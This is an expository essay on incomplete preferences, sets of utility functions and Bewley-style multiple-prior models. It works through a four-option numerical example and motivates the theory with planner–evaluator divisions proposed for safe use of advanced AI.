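# Incomplete preferences and sets of utility functions as models of undefined evaluations

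## Preference orders with gaps, and a planner that must act on one

A person has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, the person prefers neither and does not regard them as equally good. Standard decision theory rules this out by assuming that a rational person can rank any two outcomes. It then turns the ranking into a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Economists and philosophers have questioned the assumption since the 1950s, and some have built models of preference without it. The models most relevant here replace the single utility function with a set of them, and one option counts as better than another only if no function in the set ranks the pair the other way round.

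Gaps in a preference order are most plausible when the outcomes are unfamiliar. A person comparing two jobs can draw on years of work and on friends' reports. But nobody has lived in a society where there is no suffering and people have no say over their own lives, and someone who has to rank that society against the present one may find that they have no ranking to give. This becomes a practical problem when AI systems draw up ambitious plans and people have to judge the outcomes.

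### Planner, evaluator and executor

Several proposals for the safe use of advanced AI divide the work in this way. In what Eric Drexler calls an open agency, generative models produce many different plans on request, critics help to select among them, and separate agents carry out the chosen plan step by step, under schedules and budgets. Drexler allows that one very capable model could in principle fill any or all of these roles. In Drexler's later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, humans choose among the plans, while AI systems advise them by pointing out problems and clarifying trade-offs. The researcher known as davidad proposed a similar division in 2022, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. One part of davidad's system learns a model of the world and elicits from people how desirable they find its possible futures, another part plans using the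 model and those desirabilities, and another acts in real time.

The planner is the AI system that proposes plans, the evaluator is the person or group that judges their outcomes, and the executor is the process that carries out an approved plan. This division leaves the final judgement to people, but it assumes that they have one. A capable planner can describe far more futures than the evaluator has ever thought about.

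Davidad's draft led to Safeguarded AI, a research programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. In the programme's May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Nora Ammann lists eliciting and aggregating preferences among its leading open concerns. Any safety specification involves choices about acceptable risk and trade-offs between competing preferences. The programme is seeking methods for combining the preferences of many stakeholders even where information about them is "partial or partially uncertain", as Ammann says it is in real cases. The original 2024 thesis aimed to build consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a mathematically verified "gatekeeper". Ammann now thinks timely international agreement on that is less likely, and funding has shifted towards tools for formal modelling and verification. The problem of partial preferences remains even without the gatekeeper,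 because proving that a system meets its specification doesn't show that the specification matches what people would accept.

### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference order is a relation, "at least as good as", over a set of options. It is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, then p is at least as good as r). Two options are equally good when each is at least as good as the other. A person strictly prefers p to q when p is at least as good as q but q is not at least as good as p. The order is complete if it ranks every pair of options, either one above the other or as equals. If neither of two options is at least as good as the other, they are incomparable, and the order is incomplete.

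Plans rarely have certain results, so the options have to include lotteries, which yield various outcomes with stated probabilities. A lottery's expected utility under a given utility function is the sum of its outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. If a treatment has a 0.9 chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 0.1 chance of an outcome worth 0, its expected utility is 9, so it ranks above a sure outcome worth 8 under that function.

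Comparisons between lotteries usually have to satisfy the independence axiom, under which mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their ranking unchanged. In symbols, for any proportion λ above 0 and below 1, p is at least as good as q exactly when λp + (1 − λ)r is at least as good as λq + (1 − λ)r. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person receives r or whichever of p and q they chose beforehand. If the coin lands on r, the choice made no difference, so only the comparison of p with q should count.

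Preferences with gaps can satisfy independence, but a single utility function cannot represent them. Bales, Cohen and Handfield explain why in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Utilities are real numbers, and of any two real numbers, either one is larger or they are equal. A utility function therefore ranks every pair of options, including pairs on which the person has no view. Without such a function, a person with gaps has no expected utilities to compare, so the standard theory cannot guide any of their choices.

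According to *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025), Robert Aumann argued as early as 1962 that completeness is too strong an assumption to describe economic behaviour. The usual remedy is to replace the single utility function with a set of them. A preference order has a multi-utility representation if there is a set of utility functions such that one lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every function in the set. If one function favours the first lottery and another favours the second, the person "reserves a judgment", in the phrase of *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026). If the set contains only one function, the representation is ordinary expected utility. Each function in the set gives a complete ranking that agrees with every comparison the person does make, and such a ranking is called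 admissible. *Revealed Convex Preference* (2026) interprets the comparisons on which all the functions agree as the preferences the person is confident about.

The model also distinguishes disagreement within a group from gaps in each member's preferences. Five people may disagree even if each has a complete ranking, but their individual rankings may also be incomplete. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* therefore gives each individual, and the social planner who acts for them, a separate set of utility functions. Replacing a divided committee with a single member would end the disagreement but might leave the gaps in that member's own preferences.

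### Telling a gap from a tie

A person who cannot choose between two options may regard them as equally good or find them incomparable. We can distinguish these cases by slightly improving one option and checking whether the person then prefers it.

Bales and colleagues describe a man who can save either his mother from a flood or his father from an avalanche, and who has no preference between the two. He then remembers that the government offers free grief counselling to relatives of flood victims but not to relatives of avalanche victims. Saving his father and getting the counselling is better than saving his father without it. If the two original options were equally good, anything better than one would also be better than the other, so reason would require him to save his father and let his mother drown for the sake of the counselling. At least some people would reject that conclusion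 without being irrational. For them the original options were not equal, and since they preferred neither, the options were incomparable.

The stakes need not be high. Someone torn between bowling and a picnic may remain just as torn on learning that the tram to the picnic costs ten cents more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, which Henrik Andersson and Nien-hê Hsieh revised in 2025, traces the argument to a hint by the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954 and to a version that R. Duncan Luce presented in 1958 and credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example, from Joseph Raz, is a choice between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, in which a slightly better legal career still does not seem better than the musical one. Ruth Chang later named the argument the Small Improvement Argument.

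Philosophers disagree about what the test shows. Some hold that the careers have a definite order but we don't know what it is. John Broome and others think that "better than" is vague, like "bald", so one of the ordinary relations holds but it is indeterminate which. Chang accepts that the options are not equal but holds that they can still be compared. In Chang's view, Mozart and Michelangelo are "on a par" in creativity, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

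Only some of these distinctions matter to a planner. Options on a par count as incomparable in the sense defined above, since neither is at least as good as the other. A set of utility functions also represents vagueness quite naturally, with one function for each way of making "better" precise. Whether a gap reflects ignorance does matter, because people can sometimes find out what they do not yet know.

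Most current methods for teaching AI systems human preferences cannot register a gap. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the people who supply the data generally have to state a preference between two alternatives and cannot answer that they are incomparable. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) identifies the most common model of choice as one in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its expected utility, with the utility scaled by a factor for how reliably the person chooses. Under this model, someone who picks each of two options half the time must value them equally. But a person who has no ranking and picks haphazardly would produce the same data. The fitted function would then treat the gap as a tie, so any small improvement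 to either option would tip the system's choice.

### Unknown rankings and rankings that do not exist

An evaluator may have a complete ranking that nobody has yet identified, or may have no complete ranking at all. Isaac Levi (1985), in *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, drew this distinction for probabilities and extended it to utilities. On what Levi calls the "black box" reading, a set of functions is a list of rival hypotheses about the one function to which the person is committed. On the "permissibility" reading, the person may use any function in the set, and no further fact makes one of them correct. Levi (1999), in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, reserves "imprecise" for a judgement that is definite but unidentified and "indeterminate" for one that is not definite. The same mathematics serves for both because it licenses the same comparisons. If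 every function in the set ranks p above q, then p is better on either reading; if the functions conflict, nobody is entitled to assert a ranking on either reading. Questions can narrow down a list of hypotheses, but a person with no ranking would have to form one in order to answer. Levi also points out that someone with a single hidden function ought to choose by it in every situation, while someone with several permissible functions has no such obligation.

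Ammann's wording, about partial information, most naturally describes a ranking that exists but is hard to find. There are also reasons to expect cases where no ranking exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure because of what those values are, not because of human ignorance. If Berlin is right, asking people more questions will not reveal a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from psychology. In their view, people construct preferences from reasons and values when they need to choose, and sometimes the reasons don't settle the choice. Their example is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom.

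Neither argument is conclusive. Moral philosophers dispute Berlin's claim, and if people construct their preferences, a ranking missing today might exist next year. But the constructive view suggests that gaps should be most common among outcomes no one has had to choose between, which are the ones an ambitious planner is likely to propose.

### Four options and one unsettled weight

A small numerical example makes the problem definite. Every outcome has two scores, x for how far people shape their own lives and y for freedom from suffering. The value of an outcome is

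w·x + (1 − w)·y,

where the weight w measures how much self-direction counts relative to freedom from suffering. The evaluators agree on the scores. About the weight they settle only that it lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7. Each weight in that range gives one utility function, and together these functions form the set. In the terms of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who divide human decisions into evaluating, commensurating and deciding, the evaluators have finished evaluating and have got only part of the way through commensurating.

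The planner has four options. S is the status quo, which results if the planner does nothing. A is a familiar kind of reform that improves both scores a little. B and C are radically new worlds. In B, people direct their own lives more than anyone does today, but they suffer a great deal. In C, suffering is almost unimaginably rare, but people have no say in how they live.

| Option | Scores (x, y) | Value | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
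|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S, status quo | (5, 5) | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A, familiar reform | (6, 6) | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| B, new world | (12, 1) | 1 + 11w | 4.3 | 6.5 | 8.7 |
| C, new world | (0, 13) | 13 − 13w | 9.1 | 6.5 | 3.9 |

A beats S by one point at every weight, so the evaluators definitely prefer A to S, but this is the only definite comparison among the six pairs. B is better than S only if w exceeds 4/11 (about 0.36), and better than A only if w exceeds 5/11 (about 0.45). C is better than A only if w is below 7/13 (about 0.54), and better than S only if w is below 8/13 (about 0.62). B is better than C only if w exceeds 0.5. All five thresholds fall inside the range that the evaluators have left open.

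B is incomparable with both S and A, an improved version of S. These are gaps rather than ties, because if B and S were equally good, A would be better than B. The gap is also wide. An outcome with the same score on both counts definitely beats B only if that score is above 8.7, and definitely loses to B only if it is below 4.3.

The independence axiom extends the one firm comparison, A over S, to lotteries. A fair coin toss between A and C is worth half a point more than one between S and C, whatever the weight. The evaluators can therefore rank these two gambles even though C is incomparable with both A and S.

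Levi's distinction also applies here. Suppose the evaluators turn down B and keep S. If they have a hidden weight, it is at most 4/11, so they must prefer C to A, because C is better than A at every weight below 7/13. If they have only the agreed range of weights, keeping S does not commit them to anything about C.

The example is simpler than reality in that it places the whole gap in a single number. People faced with a truly alien society might not know how to score it, or which scores to keep.

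A planner with these four options can respond in three ways. Where the evaluators' ranking has a gap, it can defer, either by keeping the status quo or by returning the question to the evaluators. It can keep to plans that rank above the status quo in every admissible ranking, which here means A. Or it can build a completion, a complete ranking that fills the gaps in the partial one, for example by fixing w at some value between 0.3 and 0.7, and then choose the top-ranked option.

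## Theorems about gambles with known odds

Each of these responses relies on a range of weights or some other set of utility functions. People report only comparisons, however, and for some pairs they report nothing. Economists have largely worked out when a set of utility functions can reproduce such incomplete comparisons between lotteries with known probabilities. (When the probabilities are unsettled too, the models use sets of probabilities as well as sets of utility functions.) A suitable set exists if the comparisons satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory other than completeness, with a strong enough form of the continuity axiom.

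### An axiom its authors doubted

The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published the central theorem of expected utility in 1947. A preference order over lotteries is complete and continuous and satisfies independence exactly when a single utility function represents it by expected value. Yet they thought it "very dubious" that completeness was an appropriate or even convenient idealisation, as McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021) recall in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern also envisaged a utility made up of several numbers instead of one, but did not develop the idea.

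Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, gave the first systematic treatment. Aumann accepted that none of the axioms describes people accurately, but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint". Some comparisons involve hypothetical situations that the person will never face, and others are too complex for intuition. People may also be willing to make only rough statements. For example, someone might prefer cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the lottery if the chances are reversed, but refuse to name the break-even point. Aumann asked whether it is rational to force a decision in such cases.

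The evaluators in the running example, who will not name an exact weight, are in much the same position. Aumann's point about hypothetical situations is weaker for them, because a planner that can bring about B or C turns a hypothetical comparison into a real one. The points about complexity and rough judgement still apply.

### A guarantee in one direction

Aumann showed that much of utility theory holds without completeness. Under the remaining axioms and a weak continuity condition, there is a utility function u such that whenever a person strictly prefers lottery p to lottery q, the expected value of u is higher under p than under q. A higher expected value does not imply a preference, because u ranks every pair of lotteries, including those the person does not rank.

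In the running example, any weight w strictly between 0.3 and 0.7 gives such a function. At w = 0.5, A is worth 6 and S is worth 5, which matches the evaluators' preference for A over S. But B is worth 6.5, so the function also ranks B above A, although the evaluators have no preference between those two. A reader given only the three values couldn't tell which ranking reflects an actual preference.

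The guarantee is still of some use, because a planner that maximises a function of this kind will never choose an option when a strictly preferred one is available. But it will choose C at a weight of 0.49 and B at 0.51, and the evaluators have given it no reason to prefer either weight.

In his 1964 correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann reported that Theorem B was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference order, as two do in the running example, or if one of two stronger conditions replaces the paper's continuity assumption. Theorem C needed a corresponding change. A second correction, the one-page *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2019), fixes "a minor error", according to the Econometric Society's *Online Comments*.

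Since the 1962 proofs, McCarthy and colleagues have also derived the one-way guarantee under a slightly stronger continuity condition. Their proof covers every space of lotteries with countably many dimensions, which includes every case with finitely many outcomes. Aumann had already shown that the guarantee can fail when the number of dimensions is uncountable.

### The expected multi-utility theorem

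A set of utility functions can separate preferences from gaps in them, which a single function cannot do. The standard result comes from *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004). *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory* (Hara, Ok and Riella, 2015) restates it as follows.

Let X be a compact metric space of prizes, and let "at least as good as" be a relation between lotteries over X. The relation is reflexive, transitive and continuous and satisfies independence if, and only if, there is a compact set U of continuous utility functions on X such that

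p is at least as good as q exactly when E(u; p) ≥ E(u; q) for every u in U,

where E(u; p) is the expected value of u under the lottery p.

Compactness is a condition on the set of prizes. Any finite set of prizes satisfies it, as does the set of all sums of money from zero to a million pounds, but the set of all sums with no upper limit does not. Continuity requires that if one sequence of lotteries approaches p, another approaches q, and each lottery in the first sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then p is at least as good as q.

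Different sets U can represent the same preferences. Multiplying a function in U by a positive number, or adding a constant to it, changes no comparison. Including a weighted average of functions already in U also changes none, since a lottery that does at least as well under each of two functions also does at least as well under their average. Two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations, together with taking limits, generate the same collection of functions from both. In the running example, the weights 0.3 and 0.7 alone represent the same preferences as the whole range between them, but the range from 0.35 to 0.7 represents different preferences.

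Preferences therefore do not determine how many functions rank one option above another, because averages of functions can be added or removed without changing any preference. They also do not determine the size of the difference between two options. Multiplying the function at w = 0.3 by ten, while leaving the one at w = 0.7 unchanged, preserves every comparison but increases B's shortfall against S at w = 0.3 from 0.7 to 7. The scores in the example do provide a common scale, but it comes from the evaluators' agreement about scoring, not from their preferences between lotteries. A rule such as maximin, which compares values across functions, depends on that extra information.

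### From preferences to a cone

The proof represents preferences as a geometric shape and derives the utility functions from its edges. McCarthy and colleagues credit Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells (1998) with first using this method for sets of utility functions. The method is easiest to follow when the list of outcomes is finite.

We can write each lottery as a list of probabilities, one for each outcome. When a person gives up lottery q for lottery p, the list p − q shows how much each probability changes. This list is a direction in the space of lotteries.

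Under independence, whether p is at least as good as q depends only on the direction of p − q, not on the starting lottery q. Suppose p − q equals p′ − q′, and p is at least as good as q. By independence, mixing p and q half and half with q′ preserves their ranking, so ½p + ½q′ is at least as good as ½q + ½q′. Since the two differences are equal, ½p + ½q′ is the same lottery as ½p′ + ½q. So ½p′ + ½q is at least as good as ½q′ + ½q. Independence also permits removing the common half, which leaves p′ at least as good as q′.

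The size of the swap does not matter either. If we mix p and q each with a third lottery r, giving p or q weight λ, the difference between them shrinks from p − q to λ(p − q). By independence, the comparison stays the same.

A direction is favourable if it leads from some lottery to one at least as good. Stretching or shrinking a favourable direction gives another. Adding two of them does too, by transitivity, because a person can make one swap after the other. The favourable directions therefore form a convex cone. Continuity makes the cone closed, which means it contains its boundary.

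If a direction d lies outside a closed convex cone, a standard theorem of geometry says that some hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) passes through the origin with the whole cone on one side and d strictly on the other. The coefficients in the hyperplane's equation, one for each outcome, are a utility function u. Multiplying each change in probability by the coefficient for that outcome and adding the results gives E(u; p) − E(u; q). This sum is zero or positive for every favourable direction, so u agrees with every comparison the person makes, but it is negative for d.

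The set U consists of all the functions obtained in this way. If p is at least as good as q, every function in U gives p at least as high an expected value as q. If it is not, p − q lies outside the cone, and at least one function in U gives p a lower expected value than q. This establishes the "exactly when" in the theorem. If preferences are complete, every direction or its opposite is favourable, so the cone fills half the space (unless the person is indifferent between everything). Only one hyperplane bounds such a cone, which gives von Neumann and Morgenstern's single utility function as a special case.

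### The cone for the four options

The cone for the running example fits on a sheet of graph paper. The value formula is linear in the scores, so the expected value of a lottery depends only on its average scores, and each lottery becomes a point in the plane. Swapping q for p changes the averages by some amounts Δx and Δy. The swap is favourable if

w·Δx + (1 − w)·Δy ≥ 0 for every w from 0.3 to 0.7.

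As w varies, the left-hand side follows a straight line, so its lowest value is at one end of the range. Checking the two ends is therefore enough, and the infinitely many conditions reduce to two:

3Δx + 7Δy ≥ 0 and 7Δx + 3Δy ≥ 0.

Each condition limits the favourable directions to one side of a line through the origin, and together the conditions leave a wedge. One edge of the wedge goes 7 to the right and 3 down, which means the evaluators accept a loss of three points of freedom from suffering for a gain of seven points of self-direction. The other edge goes 3 to the left and 7 up, which means they accept a loss of three points of self-direction for a gain of seven points of freedom from suffering.

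| Swap | Change (Δx, Δy) | Gain at w = 0.3 | Gain at w = 0.7 | Inside the wedge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to A | (1, 1) | 1.0 | 1.0 | yes |
| S to B | (7, −4) | −0.7 | 3.7 | no |
| S to C | (−5, 8) | 4.1 | −1.1 | no |
| A to B | (6, −5) | −1.7 | 2.7 | no |
| A to C | (−6, 7) | 3.1 | −2.1 | no |
| B to C | (−12, 12) | 4.8 | −4.8 | no |
| A to a fair coin toss between B and C | (0, 1) | 0.7 | 0.3 | yes |

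Where the gains have opposite signs, the reverse swap is also outside the wedge, so the two options are incomparable. B narrowly fails to be better than the status quo. If its score for freedom from suffering were 2 instead of 1, the swap from S to B would lie exactly on the edge of the wedge.

The coin toss in the last row has average scores of 6 and 7, and A has scores of 6 and 6. The evaluators therefore definitely prefer the toss to A, although they have no preference between A and either of the worlds the toss might produce. This result bears on the philosopher Harvey Lederman's argument against independence.

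The wedge measures about 136 degrees, and if it were narrower, the evaluators could compare fewer pairs of lotteries. If they settled on a single weight, the wedge would widen to 180 degrees and they could compare every pair. If they allowed every weight from 0 to 1, it would narrow to 90 degrees, and they would prefer one lottery to another only if it had a higher average on one score and no lower an average on the other.

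### What continuity excludes

Suppose an evaluator gives freedom from suffering (y) absolute priority and considers self-direction (x) only to break ties. This evaluator's preferences have no gaps. The evaluator welcomes any change that raises y, even slightly, however much it lowers x, and any change that raises x while leaving y the same. The favourable directions fill the upper half of the plane but include only the right-hand half of its boundary, so the cone is not closed.

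No set of ordinary utility functions represents these preferences. If a function gives x any positive weight, a large enough loss of x will outweigh a small gain in y, which contradicts the evaluator's priorities. If it gives x no weight, it assigns the same value to scores of (6, 5) and (5, 5), though the evaluator prefers the first. Hara and colleagues recount that Melvin Hausner and James Wendel found in 1952 that representing complete preferences without continuity requires a list of utility functions in strict order of priority. Anyone who holds that no amount of comfort could make up for the slightest loss of freedom has preferences of this kind. Continuity excludes this recognisable moral view, even though Hara and colleagues describe continuity as a basic regularity condition that nobody can test empirically.

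For people with gaps, continuity also means that adding an arbitrarily small chance of a worse result can turn a strict preference into a gap. The improved version of B, with scores of 12 and 2, is worth 5 at w = 0.3, the same as S, and more than S at every higher weight, so the evaluators strictly prefer it. If we add a small probability ε of getting a world with scores of 4 and 4 instead, the expected value at w = 0.3 falls to 5 − ε, which is less than the value of S. The preference then becomes a gap, however small ε is.

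Von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom rules this out because it requires that a small enough risk of something worse never cancel a strict preference. The multi-utility theorem uses a different condition, under which weak preferences survive in the limit. The two conditions are equivalent for complete preferences that satisfy independence, but not for preferences with gaps. McCarthy and colleagues note that if small changes never destroy a strict preference, and mixture continuity (a mild form of the limit condition) also holds, then the person has either no gaps or no strict preferences. The evaluators' preference for A over S is safe from very small risks because A is a full point ahead at every weight, a margin that a plan on the edge of the wedge lacks.

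Mixture continuity requires that if every mixture of lotteries x and y that contains some x is strictly preferred to z, then y is at least as good as z. Every order with a multi-utility representation satisfies this condition. McCarthy and colleagues found that the condition, together with independence, guarantees a representation when the space of lotteries has countably many dimensions. But every space with uncountably many dimensions has a preference order that meets both conditions and that no set of utility functions represents. The cone of such an order contains the end point of any line segment that otherwise lies inside it, but some directions outside the cone cannot be separated from it by a hyperplane.

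They also found an extra axiom that restores the theorem. It requires a countable list of benchmark preferences such that every other preference is at most finitely many times as strong as one on the list.

Leonetti (2022), in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, settles a question that Dubra and colleagues left open about lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. With a suitable continuity condition, the representation theorem holds for these lotteries if the set of all possible outcomes is finite or countably infinite, and fails if the set is uncountable. The original theorem covers some uncountable sets, such as the amounts of money in an interval, because it uses a stronger continuity condition, under which two lotteries are close when their outcomes are nearly the same.

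These failures should not affect a planner that describes outcomes in words, because there are only countably many finite texts and the theorem holds for countable sets of outcomes. The evaluator with absolute priorities is a more serious problem, because that case arises with just two scores.

### How few functions are enough

Two utility functions are enough to represent the evaluators' preferences in the running example. The ranking from best to worst is C, A, S, B at w = 0.3 and B, A, S, C at w = 0.7. The two rankings agree only in placing A above S, which is the evaluators' one definite comparison between the options.

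The order dimension of a partial ranking of finitely many options is the smallest number of complete rankings that reproduces it in this way. It is also the smallest number of utility functions needed to represent the partial ranking when no lotteries have to be compared. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) point out that computing a utility with the fewest components is NP-hard, and that even deciding whether three rankings suffice is NP-complete. No known method solves every such problem in time polynomial in the number of options, and one exists only if P equals NP. The problem is difficult because every incomparable pair needs two rankings that disagree about it, but moving an option up or down in a ranking also changes its position relative to many others.

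Drago and colleagues propose a method for learning preferences from data in which a human expert compares two courses of behaviour and may answer that they are incomparable. The method then fits several utility functions to the answers. Because the smallest number of utility functions is so hard to compute, they assume that the designer already knows how many objectives there are. The fitting is still harder than usual, because with two or more objectives, no model that meets their basic requirements has a loss function that is convex in the differences in utility. An algorithm that improves its fit step by step may therefore stop at one that is not the best.

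A planner can respect the comparisons people have made without finding the smallest set. Given a finite list of comparisons, it can check whether a new one follows by testing whether p − q is a sum of the favourable directions on the list, each multiplied by a non-negative number. This is a linear programming problem, which computers can solve efficiently. In *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, Aryal (2025) builds a similar cone from comparisons between sure options, without asking anyone to evaluate a lottery. With finitely many options, this cone is always closed, so no separate continuity axiom is needed.

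### Gaps in theory and gaps in people

The multi-utility theorem implies that if someone satisfies the axioms, every gap in their preferences is a disagreement between admissible rankings, whatever the reason for the gap. Independence works in both directions, so mixing both options with the same third lottery cannot close a gap. Evaluators who cannot rank B against S should also be unable to rank a 1% chance of B against a 1% chance of S when the other 99% is the same in both lotteries. An experimenter could check this, because someone who can rank these lotteries but not B and S does not fit the model.

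A representation theorem cannot establish whether the gaps in people's preferences behave like this, which is an empirical question. There are reasons to doubt that they do. Hara and colleagues observe that many people in experiments violate completeness, transitivity or independence, and most attempts to generalise the theory have weakened independence. McCarthy and colleagues defend independence as a plausible norm for choices under uncertainty but not for mixtures in general, since few people's preferences over proportions of coffee, milk and sugar satisfy it.

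Hara and colleagues prove a result under weaker assumptions: any reflexive relation that satisfies independence can be represented by a collection of sets of utility functions, with each set called a coalition. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when every coalition contains some function that ranks the first at least as high as the second. If the relation is also transitive and continuous, and the space of prizes is compact, each coalition can consist of a single function, which gives the multi-utility theorem again.

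Suppose the evaluators in the running example decline to rank world B or world C against A, and also decline to rank the coin toss between B and C against A. No range of weights can then describe their preferences, because the toss has a higher average score than A for freedom from suffering and the same average for self-direction. Either they violate independence, or the average scores leave out something they care about, such as the risk itself.

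## Theorems for cases where the odds are unsettled too

Plans for new institutions rarely come with stated probabilities. Evaluators may agree on how good it would be for a reform to succeed and how bad it would be for it to fail, but still have no settled probability of success. The economist Truman Bewley built the standard model of this situation in *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986). He dropped the completeness axiom from the usual theory of choice under uncertainty and added a rule about when people abandon the status quo. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where they are not.

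### Acts and sets of probabilities

When the odds are unknown, the options are acts. An act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, meaning each way the relevant facts might turn out. A reform that gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 6 if it fails is an act with two states. In the setting that Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann introduced in 1963, the outcome in each state is a lottery with known odds, as if a horse race decided which roulette wheel to spin. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state, so the independence axiom applies to acts as it does to lotteries.

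Complete preferences that satisfy the usual axioms determine one utility function and one probability for each state. Without completeness, there is still one utility function u, but a set P of probability distributions over the states replaces the single one:

f is preferred to g exactly when E(p; u(f)) > E(p; u(g)) for every p in P,

where E(p; u(f)) is the expected utility of act f when the states have the probabilities p.

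Bewley proved this for finitely many states. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues extended it to infinitely many in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model* (2009), taking "at least as good as" as the basic relation. They assume familiar conditions such as transitivity, continuity and independence. They also assume monotonicity, which means that an act is at least as good as another overall if its outcome is at least as good as the other's in every state. Finally, they assume that people can rank any two acts that each give the same outcome in every state.

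If we write each act as a list of utilities, one for each state, the swaps that a person finds favourable form a closed convex cone bounded by hyperplanes, as in the multi-utility theorem. By monotonicity, the cone contains every swap that lowers utility in no state, so a hyperplane's coefficients cannot be negative. Dividing them by their total makes them add up to 1, so they are probabilities.

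Probabilities must add up to 1, so they can't be rescaled, and the preferences determine the closed convex set P uniquely. A worst-case rule over P therefore needs only the preferences, while the same rule over a set of utility functions needs more information.

The strict and weak versions of the theorem can disagree in marginal cases. Suppose one act pays 1 if it rains and 0 otherwise, another always pays 0, and nobody knows anything about the chance of rain. For Gilboa and colleagues, the bet on rain is strictly preferred because it does better under some probabilities and worse under none, but for Bewley it is not, because the chance of rain might be zero, and then the two acts are equally good.

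### Inertia

Suppose the status quo pays 0 whatever happens, and the evaluators put the reform's chance of success somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. If the chance is p, the reform has an expected value of

10p − 6(1 − p) = 16p − 6.

This runs from −1.2 at p = 0.3 to 3.6 at p = 0.6 and crosses zero at p = 0.375. The reform and the status quo are therefore incomparable.

The representation does not determine what the evaluators will choose, because it describes only the comparisons they make, and they do not compare these two options. They could adopt the reform, reject it or toss a coin without contradicting any of their preferences. Bewley needed a separate assumption about behaviour, inertia, to predict their choice. Under inertia, people leave the status quo only for an option they prefer to it, so these evaluators refuse the reform. They also refuse the opposite bet, which loses 10 if the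 reform would succeed and gains 6 if it would fail, because its expected value ranges from −3.6 to 1.2.

Someone with a single probability would take one side or the other, unless that probability was exactly 0.375. But a very cautious person with complete preferences, who judges each bet by its lowest expected value, would also refuse both sides, so refusing both does not prove that a person has a gap. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl designed choices that can distinguish Bewley's model from complete preferences, and reported evidence for Bewley's.

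Inertia also leaves open what people do when several options beat the status quo. Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, addresses this by starting from a person's choices under each possible status quo, rather than assuming gaps and inertia as Bewley does. He assumes status quo bias, meaning that if the person prefers f to g when f is not the status quo, they strictly prefer f when it is. With suitable continuity, monotonicity and independence axioms, this implies that the person acts on a set of probabilities and leaves the status quo only for an act that does better under all of them. To choose among several such acts, the person combines the expected utilities under the different probabilities into one score. If their choices without a status quo satisfy full independence, the score is expected utility under one probability distribution from the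 interior of the set.

### Small bets and large ones

Bewley kept the independence axiom, which implies that scaling all the payoffs up or down cannot create or remove a gap in someone's preferences. Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, doubts this. Someone who has seen nine black balls in 15 draws, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls might gladly take a bet that pays $15 on black and loses $10 on white, which is favourable if the chance of black is above 0.4. If the stakes were multiplied by 100,000, so that the bet paid $1.5 million or lost $1 million, they might have no view on whether to take it. Hill supposes that this person's utility is proportional to money, so ordinary risk aversion does not explain the change. The strength of the evidence does, because a statistical test on the 15 draws rejects a chance of 0.4 at the 10% significance level,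 which may be enough to justify risking $10 but not $1 million.

Transitivity may fail too. The same person may be willing to add one more copy of the small bet at every step, and 99,999 such steps lead from the small bet to the large one. Hill proposes that people have a definite preference only when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is high enough for the stakes. In effect, the set of probabilities widens as the stakes rise.

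If Hill is right, approving a small trial doesn't imply approving the full plan. Evaluators might use the range from 0.4 to 0.6 for a trial of the reform in one town, where the reform's expected value is at least 0.4, and the range from 0.3 to 0.6 for the whole country. They would then approve the trial and refuse the national reform, although under Bewley's model they would treat the two alike.

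### Gaps in belief and gaps in taste

People in Bewley's model know how much they value every outcome. Their preferences are incomplete only because their beliefs are incomplete, and the axiom of Gilboa and colleagues about acts with a constant outcome rules out any other source. For the evaluators comparing world B with the status quo, the unsettled weight is a gap in taste, not belief. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, give a medical example in which a patient may have no clear preference between a treatment that offers 20 more years of life at 70% quality and one that offers 15 years at 90%, even if both forecasts are certain.

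Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, found conditions under which the two kinds of gap never occur together. If preferences in the Anscombe–Aumann setting satisfy independence, continuity and a property they call partial completeness, those preferences can be represented by either a single utility function with a set of probability distributions or a single probability distribution with a set of utility functions.

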